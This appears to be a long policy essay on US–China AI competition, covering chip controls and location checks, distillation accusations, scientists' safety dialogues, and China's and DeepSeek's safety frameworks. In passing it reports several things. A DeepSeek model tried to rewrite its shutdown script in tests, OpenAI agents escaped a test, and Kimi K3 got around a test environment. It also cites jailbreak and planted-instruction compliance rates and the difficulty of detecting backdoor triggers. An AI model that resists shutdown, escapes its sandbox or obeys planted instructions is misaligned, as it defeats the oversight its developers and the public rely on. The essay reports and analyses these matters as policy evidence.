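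Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, add that a longer lead would give Washington leverage in negotiations over AI risks. The rare-earth dispute showed that chip access has bargaining value, but Washington used it to get minerals rather than to negotiate over AI risks.

### The argument that controls make safety look like containment

China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". It accused him of trying to curb China's AI development and shut China out of global governance, according to Reuters' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. The foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). These responses were easy to make because Amodei called for global coordination and tighter controls on China in the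 same plan. He also runs a company that competes with Chinese developers.

The United States would impose the same chip controls whether it planned to use its lead for safety or to dominate, so Beijing cannot infer its intentions from the controls. Like Rendall and colleagues, Bauschard fears that China might act before the American lead became overwhelming.

In the stag hunt from the first section, each side needed to see at least a two-thirds chance that the other would restrain itself before doing the same. A lead changes this threshold differently for each side. Suppose it protects the United States well enough to raise its payoff for restraining itself while China races from 0 to 1.5. Washington's threshold then falls to one-third. But China starts from behind, so restraining itself while America races is even worse for it. If that payoff is −2, Beijing's threshold rises to four-fifths.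 Beijing therefore needs more trust to restrain itself, while the export controls give it less reason to trust Washington.

The Chinese statements are weaker evidence than they seem, since China might have said much the same about any American proposal to slow down. China passed up H200s that its developers could have used, which suggests that it takes the danger of dependence seriously, though helping Huawei is also a motive. But it agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel less than two weeks after its foreign ministry attacked the essay, and Xi met Trump on the day the rental rule took effect, so the controls have not prevented narrow cooperation. Nobody can say whether China would have accepted more without the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach is upending progress towards a global safety framework, but China also resisted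 American safety proposals for reasons unrelated to chips.

### Chips that report their location

A server can check roughly where a chip is because no signal travels faster than light. From a known location, the server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler would have to copy the key to make it seem nearer.

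For example, an American supplier might sell chips to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur and check their location from a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. A reply within 6 milliseconds would rule out China, because a signal to Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, and back would take nearly 20. The method is too coarse to distinguish a site in northern Vietnam from one just across the Chinese border. A chip in Kuala Lumpur would also pass the test if a company in Beijing were renting it, so the November rule relies on data centres to find out who owns their customers.

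In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips for export and make exporters report diversion or tampering. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company. It asked Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20, which are hidden ways to access or control a chip remotely, and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer argued publicly against building kill switches into them.

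The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor and had an interest in steering buyers towards Huawei, but its worry had some basis. The signed reply that gives an American official evidence that a customer has kept the terms of a licence would also show a foreign server where a Chinese data centre's chips are, how many it has and when they are running. With a lock like Foster's, Washington could also switch them off. This is the same trade-off between transparency and security as in the Cold War, except that the means of inspection is built into the equipment.

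Engineers could make the check less threatening by giving the chip no way to receive commands, letting buyers examine the code, and having a third country run the servers. Chinese buyers would still have to trust hardware designed in America. Stricter American checks would also give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips would not report to American servers.

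## Theft accusations: the 2015 hacking pledge and the 2026 distillation dispute

Chip controls do less to protect the American lead if Chinese companies can learn from American models over the internet. American officials say Chinese companies do this on an industrial scale, and some call it theft. The two countries have quarrelled over theft before, and in 2015 they pledged to end one kind of it.

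On 25 September 2015, during a state visit to Washington, Xi Jinping agreed with President Barack Obama that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covered trade secrets and other confidential business information but, according to Conventus Law (2015), applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* adds that senior officials were to meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side responded.

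The pledge did not cover spying for military or security purposes, so a Chinese agency could still break into an American arms manufacturer to study its missiles. That distinction suited Washington, which did a great deal of security spying and said it did not steal for its companies. The pledge also did not cover a company that hacked a competitor without government support, or an engineer who took files out on a memory stick. It provided for no inspectors or penalties. But both governments put it in writing, which they did not do for the Shenzhen promise on military AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains nearly the same wording, and adds that states and companies should not seek commercial benefits "by illegal methods".

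### Counting break-ins

The best public evidence of what followed came from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 hacking groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. FireEye found 262 network break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. It traced the groups to China through clues such as their tools, working hours and the language settings in their malware.

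FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye was tracking 60 to 70 active Chinese groups in 2013, and in the nine months after the pledge it saw 13 of them break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

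FireEye saw mainly what happened to its own customers, and a group that learned to hide would have dropped out of its count. The monthly figures also seem to count each break-in in every month it lasted, since 262 cases over 40 months averages fewer than seven new ones a month. Defenders could therefore have lowered the count by removing intruders faster, even if the hackers had tried just as hard.

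FireEye could not always tell whether a break-in violated the pledge. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group hacked an American technology company and collected files on navigation software, which could have military or commercial uses. Without knowing who received the files in China, FireEye could not say whether the group was spying for the military or stealing for a company.

### Why the hacking fell and came back

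Chinese hacking of American companies began to decline in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started the decline. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, the first such charges against employees of a foreign state. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* quotes Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's new chief executive, who credited the decline to these charges and to the embarrassment of a 2013 report that exposed the officers' unit. Mandia's firm had written that report, so he had some interest in thinking it mattered.

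Hacking fell most steeply in the summer of 2015, which is consistent with China responding to the threat of sanctions. Obama had authorized sanctions on foreign hackers that April, and in August newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. FireEye suggests that China may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit. That might explain the low activity that summer, but activity was still low the following May.

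Xi had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. He was centralizing control of the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends, so an officer who stole designs for a friend's company would have been a problem for him as well as for Obama. The largest reorganization of the military's hacking units came on 31 December 2015, after the decline in hacking had begun, though it could have helped the decline last. However, FireEye found no sign that the groups had changed their behaviour together, which makes it less likely that a single order from Xi explains the decline.

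The pledge probably helped by giving Xi a way to avoid sanctions while making a change he partly wanted anyway. It required little trust because Obama could threaten penalties and American security companies could watch for break-ins without China's permission.

By November 2018, however, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) had found that Chinese cyber theft had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since March of that year (quoted in FreightWaves). USTR cited data from the security firm Carbon Black that showed a sharp rise in attacks on manufacturers. USTR (2018) concluded that China had "not fundamentally altered" its practices. China largely denied that there was a problem, according to Tax Notes' *China's Unfair Trade Practices Continue, U.S. Finds*.

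This evidence is weaker than FireEye's. More attacks on manufacturers do not necessarily mean more theft by the Chinese state, and USTR was defending the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods, including those imposed on about $200 billion of imports in September 2018. Its comparison also starts in March 2018, so it does not cover the nearly two years after FireEye's count ended.

The trade war may itself explain why the hacking returned. Obama had held sanctions in reserve, and China could avoid them by behaving better. By 2018 Washington was already imposing tariffs over a much longer list of complaints, so China had less to lose by hacking. The military's hacking units may instead have finished reorganizing and resumed work with better methods, which would fit the "sophistication" USTR described. Or the hacking may never have fallen as far as FireEye thought. The public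 evidence does not show which explanation is right.

### Learning from another company's model

Distillation trains one model on another model's answers, which does not require a break-in. Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. It collects many broken programs, sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It discards repairs that don't work. Then it trains its own model to predict the remaining answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adjusting the model's parameters to make those answers more likely.

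Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, so they needed to pay for each difficult answer only once. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's models.

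American companies have trouble spotting this because a customer who wants a program fixed and a developer who wants training data can send the same request. The difference shows up, if at all, in patterns of use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their usage limits at once. But an ordinary software company whose AI agents work overnight could look much the same.

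*Watermark Basins* (2026) explains that distillers can also spread their requests over many accounts and resellers so that no single stream looks suspicious. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer who asked Claude 20 questions each working day would reach in seven weeks.

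Distillation is also common outside China. American companies distil their own large models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Stanford and Berkeley trained two early academic models, Alpaca and Vicuna, on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at xAI, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Beren, a developer at the American company Zyphra, writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that his company also distils, because it is much cheaper than paying people to write training data.

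No law forbids distillation as such. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it through their terms of use, so a customer who uses their models' output to build a competing model without permission breaks a contract. Creating accounts under false names, or tricking a model into revealing reasoning that its developer keeps hidden, may also break the law. Courts have not settled whether training on a competitor's output infringes its intellectual property.

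### The accusations and the evidence for them

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. He wrote that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American companies and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable, but announced no sanctions. He also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses. The day before the memorandum, a House committee had approved a bill that would require the government to publish a list of offenders and would authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's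 *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further and named companies. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They say the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and reached American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from.

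Some details suggest that investigators saw actual requests. For example, the agencies say that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing that it was a MiniMax product. But they published no account records or samples that would let outsiders check who sent what, and some of the dates they gave appear to conflict. They say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have given the wrong end date.

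They also name 18 American models as sources for Moonshot AI, including GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI allows others to build on. Including it blurs the line between forbidden and permitted use, which is what the dispute is about.

At private talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this conduct could amount to theft. Reuters reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no commitments. China publicly called the September accusation groundless. When Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards.

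Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses the American side of double standards. Its best example is Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading millions of pirated books. The paper also cites Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 without saying so at first. This example is weaker because Moonshot AI had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic tries to keep Claude out of China.

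The charge that Beijing knew is plausible but vague. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but does not tell companies to distil American models. Chinese developers have recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organized collection begins. They would probably not have needed to ask if they were already following a government plan.

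### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the capability gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Kratsios made a more modest claim in the memorandum than the official did, saying that the copies lacked the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

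Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open American model Olmo 3, analyzed Anthropic's figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to noticeably affect its next model. If each exchange with the other two contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, they would have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That would be a substantial amount, since one of Olmo 3's training sets had 20 billion. The "billions of tokens" in the September advisory are harder to interpret, because the phrase could mean less than one such set or many.

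Distilled answers are most useful early in training, when a model is learning how to approach a new kind of task. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage, and another model's answers can't replace them. Lambert and the Zyphra developer both think the largest improvements now come from this later training.

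They are probably right about how training works, but it does not follow that distillation saves little time. A company that skips months of collecting good examples reaches the later stage sooner. The Institute for Progress estimate in the previous section, that distillation closes about half of a 13-month American lead, could be true even if reinforcement learning contributes most of a model's ability. Chinese companies have also made advances they could not have copied from a model's answers, such as DeepSeek's more efficient ways of handling long texts.

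The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how little outsiders can establish. The agencies say that Moonshot AI extracted "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had judged in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3, based on the timing of the two models. The agencies may have seen records that Lambert had not, or Moonshot AI may have collected the data and gained little from it.

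If American companies stopped distillation entirely, how fast Chinese models improved afterwards would be better evidence than any of this. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts a temporary setback, worse for independent developers than for large companies such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

### Suspicion of each other's products

American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, and each government warns that the other country's models are unsafe to use. Xiao reports that the Trump administration has considered additional security reviews of Chinese models and has restricted imports of internet-connected power inverters and advanced Chinese humanoid robots.

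American government testers at CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

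The first two findings concern weak defences and do not suggest that DeepSeek built its model to harm Americans. A model that follows a stranger's planted instructions endangers its Chinese users as much as its American ones. The third finding fits the political suspicion better, because Chinese rules require models to conform to official positions.

China has issued similar warnings about American products. In 2026 its National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Claude, and Alibaba then banned Claude internally. Anthropic was already trying to keep Chinese companies from using Claude, and the September advisory accuses Alibaba of distilling it. Both companies therefore had reasons to want Alibaba's engineers to stop using Claude, though neither trusted the other's explanation.

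Chips raise the same worry. Since January 2026, American rules have required certain advanced chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that this has increased Chinese fears of tampering. Each government also has a commercial motive to warn about foreign products, since such warnings steer customers towards domestic ones.

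The American response to distillation may worsen Chinese suspicions. The three agencies advise companies that suspect a customer of distilling to alter their answers subtly or to switch the customer to a weaker model without saying so. Either tactic could spoil a competitor's training data, but a foreign hospital or bank wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers without knowing it. Chinese officials could cite the advice as proof that American models may secretly treat foreigners differently.

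### Which doubts could a test settle?

Testers can settle how easily a model gives in to malicious requests. Chinese researchers could download the same DeepSeek model and repeat CAISI's tests, so nobody has to take the American government's word for the results. The results also stay valid for that copy, because a downloaded model does not change. Anthropic, by contrast, runs Claude on its own servers and can change it at any time, so a Chinese evaluation of Claude could soon be out of date.

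Backdoors are harder to test for, because a model could behave well until it receives a secret phrase. Five words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 100 billion billion phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about three million years. Testing can therefore reveal a backdoor but can't rule one out. It also can't show what a company does with the data that customers send to its servers. A customer can avoid sending that data by running an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did with a Chinese model in July.

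Researchers have made some progress on testing for distillation. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a model with an earlier version of itself. If the newer version was trained on Claude's answers, it should assign them a higher probability than the older version did, which means a lower average surprise score. Suppose that score falls from 1.2 to 0.9 for Claude's answers but only from 1.1 to 1.0 for GPT's. The larger drop for Claude suggests that the newer version was distilled from Claude.

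The team, which included an OpenAI researcher, tested this method on 19 models it had distilled itself. The method picked the right teacher out of four candidates every time. Without the earlier version for comparison, the same measure of surprise was right in at most 29 per cent of cases. But the researchers assumed each model had a single teacher and looked for distillation in the last stage of training, whereas the agencies accuse Moonshot AI of using 18 models, some of which may have learned from one another.

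Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some small models on a teacher's reasoning and others without it, to learn how each kind behaves, and then compared a suspect model with both. Their test caught every distilled model, with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. That is a good result for a first attempt, but at that rate a government testing 50 innocent models would expect to accuse one wrongly.

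Even a perfect test would show only that a model had learned from Claude's answers, not how it did so or whether Chinese officials knew. The developer might have bought the answers through fake accounts or found them on public websites, or the model might have picked up Claude's habits from another model. American companies could check their own records for fake accounts, but publishing those records would reveal customers' data and show distillers how to avoid detection.

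### Could a pledge against distillation work?

The 2015 pledge had advantages that a pledge on distillation would lack. Xi publicly accepted that states should not steal trade secrets for their companies, whereas his government promotes distillation as a useful technique. Many of the hackers worked for the military, so he could give them orders. Distillers work for private companies, and a promise not to "knowingly support" them would allow Beijing to ignore what they do. Giving up distillation would also hurt those companies more as chip controls tighten, because one answer from an American model can save them a lot of computing.

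A general ban on distillation would also be unfair in practice, because American companies would keep doing it to each other. A narrower pledge could forbid particular conduct, such as opening accounts under false names, reselling access in ways that hide the customer, and jailbreaking models to obtain hidden reasoning. Chinese officials made no commitments in Chengdu, but they said they were open to acting against theft, which leaves some room for such a pledge. The Chinese developers' request for guidance suggests that some of them would welcome a clear rule. Beijing could start by closing transfer stations in China. In return, American companies could promise not to use the same methods to access Chinese services.

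Washington could check such a pledge as FireEye checked the last one, by counting incidents. American companies already exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and could count fraudulent accounts together. But the pledge could appear to have worked only because the distillers had learned to hide. If the companies caught 80 per cent of the accounts one year and 20 per cent the next, their count would fall from 24,000 to 6,000 even if the true number stayed at 30,000.

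Penalties would matter at least as much as the count. In 2015 China could escape sanctions by changing its behaviour, and the hacking seems to have returned when Washington was already imposing penalties for other reasons. If Congress passes the House bill, the government could likewise remove companies from its list of offenders if they stop using false accounts and resellers. Chinese companies would have little reason to stop if they expected to stay on the list whatever they did.

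## Scientists' dialogues and parallel safety rules

Researchers from the two countries kept meeting while officials argued over distillation. Diplomats call such talks Track II dialogues, because the participants are experts who do not negotiate for their governments. They can speak more freely than officials but promise much less. If trust is growing between the two ecosystems, it should appear early among these experts, and perhaps in the safety rules that each country's companies and regulators have begun to write.

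### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Safe AI Forum, an American organization, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house in England. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, Yaqi Li counts five sessions, the later ones in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Most signatories of the dialogues' statements are senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

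In the Ditchley statement, the scientists asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, and leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. In Venice that September, they asked for emergency planning and research on verification. The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt mainly with AI systems that deceive people.

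None of these statements is binding. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so developers had moved closer to the first red line since the scientists set it.

The scientists agree more easily than their governments partly because people who travel to a meeting on catastrophic AI risk usually already think the risk is serious. Brian Tse heads Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore. In The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, he says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. His account is good evidence that specialists from rival countries can reach the same technical view, but weak evidence of what their governments would do.

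### A glossary, and one of its terms

The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Tsinghua centre where Xiao and Sun work have an older dialogue on AI and national security, with twelve rounds of talks since October 2019. Two private foundations fund the talks, so neither government can end them by cutting a budget. In August 2024 Brookings and the Tsinghua centre published a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026.

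One of its terms is "autonomous capability". If the two governments used "autonomous" as differently here as they have for weapons, Americans would apply it to anything that acts without approval, and the Chinese only to something that nobody can stop. Suppose an American official uses the incident channel to ask whether a Chinese company's escaped agent has autonomous capability. By the Chinese meaning, a Chinese official could honestly say no, because the company can still shut the agent down. If the Americans then learn that the agent has been choosing its own targets for hours, they may conclude that Beijing lied. An official who knew both meanings would have asked separately whether the agent acts without approval and whether anyone can stop it.

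The Chinese word *anquan* is harder to translate because it means both safety and security. China's main AI safety framework comes from a standards committee known as TC260. The official English translates *anquan* as "cybersecurity" in the committee's full name and as "safety" in the framework's title. In Washington, the two English words have come to suggest different policies. Li thinks "safety" implies a danger that countries share and "security" implies an advantage to maximize, and he notes that the US government removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in June 2025. A Chinese official who proposes talks on AI *anquan* could mean talks about escaped models, foreign spies, or both.

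### China's Framework 3.0

TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi came to the White House. TC260 worked under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In its preface, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency to improve itself, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

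The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express that the framework also covers models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It asks developers to check safety during training. A day after the framework's release, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to warnings from American AI researchers by calling for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he also wanted the United Nations to take the main role in governing AI.

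An American safety researcher would recognize these dangers, but the Chinese list is much longer. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, notes that it includes threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. The list also counts other countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies. The Chinese framework therefore treats the chip controls that Amodei wants for safety as a safety risk. The two governments could agree to reduce "AI safety risks" and still disagree about whether American policy is one of them.

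The framework is guidance and creates no legal duties. A mandatory Chinese standard for AI agents, which Tse thinks would be the first in the world, is still in draft.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing a model

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will assess each new model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, it will compare the model with the strongest one already available for download and with the leading closed models.

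| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| **L2** | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| **L3** | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the company's red lines |

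DeepSeek will test every model it considers for open release with its online service's safety filters removed, because people who download a model get it without them. A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI had shown in tests that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down 40 per cent of the time without filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

The boundary between L1 and L2 rises when competitors release stronger models. Suppose the strongest downloadable model scores 60 on a hacking test and a new DeepSeek model scores 65. DeepSeek has to analyse the danger, reduce it and get the committee's approval. If a competitor then publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the standard assessment. The rule is defensible, since a hacker would rather have the competitor's model. But if every company adopted it, the least cautious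 one would set the standard for the rest.

The red lines for L3 do not depend on what competitors have released, but they rest on expert judgment rather than fixed numbers. They may also have little effect on DeepSeek's releases for now. If its next models trail the best closed ones by several months, as Chinese models usually have, few of them will reach L3. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek remains committed to open weights.

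DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own management, legal, safety, product and other teams, and may invite outside experts, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of a model's safety margin. Liu thinks it is unclear whether companies will keep promises like DeepSeek's when safety conflicts with profit.

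Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian report, says that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with deliberately weakened hacking abilities. It also cites an October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis, which found that only about 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies (3.6 per cent) came with published safety test results. DeepSeek now promises that the documentation for each new model will describe the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing, which would be a large change if others followed.

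### Tracing the scientists' influence

DeepSeek's policy is the working rule most clearly linked to the dialogues. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the 2025 session in Shanghai, wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, and DeepSeek's policy refers to that framework's red-line categories. Actualno quotes DeepSeek as basing its red lines mainly on expert judgment and the emerging international discussion.

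But DeepSeek had other texts to draw on. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists almost the same four risks and also calls them systemic. American companies had published policies on cyberattacks and biological weapons before the Beijing meeting. The scientists may have helped make these categories standard, but nobody can tell from the overlap how much.

If the scientists' dialogues influenced China's official framework, they most likely did so through experts who attended international meetings and carried ideas into the drafting. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the previous version as the joint work of regulators' technical bodies, research labs, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Recent incidents could also have led the drafters to the same ideas. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, and Kimi K3 got around the limits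 of a British test environment in August. On 1 September a senior official at the Chinese cyberspace regulator warned about models doing this. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the previous version, said that academic debate seemed to have limited influence on Chinese policy.

The incident channel is another candidate. Ruhl proposed an AI hotline in 2024, and AI Safety China lists communication about AI incidents among the steps Xiao recommended in May 2026. Bessent made his proposal to He Lifeng four months later. The experts' recommendations may have influenced his proposal, or he may have drawn the obvious lesson from the July accident.

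Li considers the glossary more precise than any American government text on AI terms, but he sees no mechanism for getting its definitions to the agency that writes American technical standards. Foundations concerned with AI safety pay for the dialogues, while the think tanks that brief Congress depend more on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry. The two groups rarely work together. Li proposes appointing people to connect the dialogues with the standards bodies in both countries, which would at least create a written record.

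### Who may look inside a company

American companies made their own safety promises on 29 September 2026, when the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

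On 3 December, the day DeepSeek published its policy, the White House announced the first deadlines. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

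Amodei proposes that an independent evaluator work inside each company, with an employee's access, and follow a model through its training. If the model showed certain dangerous capabilities, it would have to pass a checkpoint. Chinese regulators have a different kind of access. Zhao writes in The Indian Express that they can inspect training data, its labelling and algorithms, and that they require some companies to pass a security assessment before launch. But these powers apply only if the company offers a service to the public in mainland China.

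| | Auditor under the US accord | Amodei's embedded evaluator | Chinese regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they examine** | Whether the company's controls work | The training process and the model's dangerous capabilities | Training data, labelling, algorithms and the finished service |
| **When** | After the company hires them | Throughout development | Mainly around and after public launch |
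| **Legal force** | None | None; Anthropic has begun to grant such access | Binding rules |
| **Main weakness** | No deadline for results | A company can refuse | Some models never become a public service |

In the July accident, OpenAI's agents escaped during a company test, when an embedded evaluator might have been watching. Chinese rules cover public services, so they are poorly suited to catching an escape during testing. They also fit open-weight models badly, because publishing a model for download may not clearly count as offering a service. But a Chinese company cannot refuse oversight by the regulator, whereas an American company can refuse to admit an evaluator.

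### What a rival learns from similar rules

If developers in both countries watch for models escaping test environments, they can warn each other of an escape with less explanation. Similar rules can also produce comparable tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether models deceive people, copy themselves to survive, or drift from safe behaviour as they expand their own memory and tools. Researchers in either country could run the same experiments on their own models.

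Testers in rival countries would need to agree on the same test set-up before they could compare results. In Concordia AI's shutdown test, one company could truthfully report 12 per cent and another 40 per cent for the same DeepSeek model, depending on whether they left the filters on.

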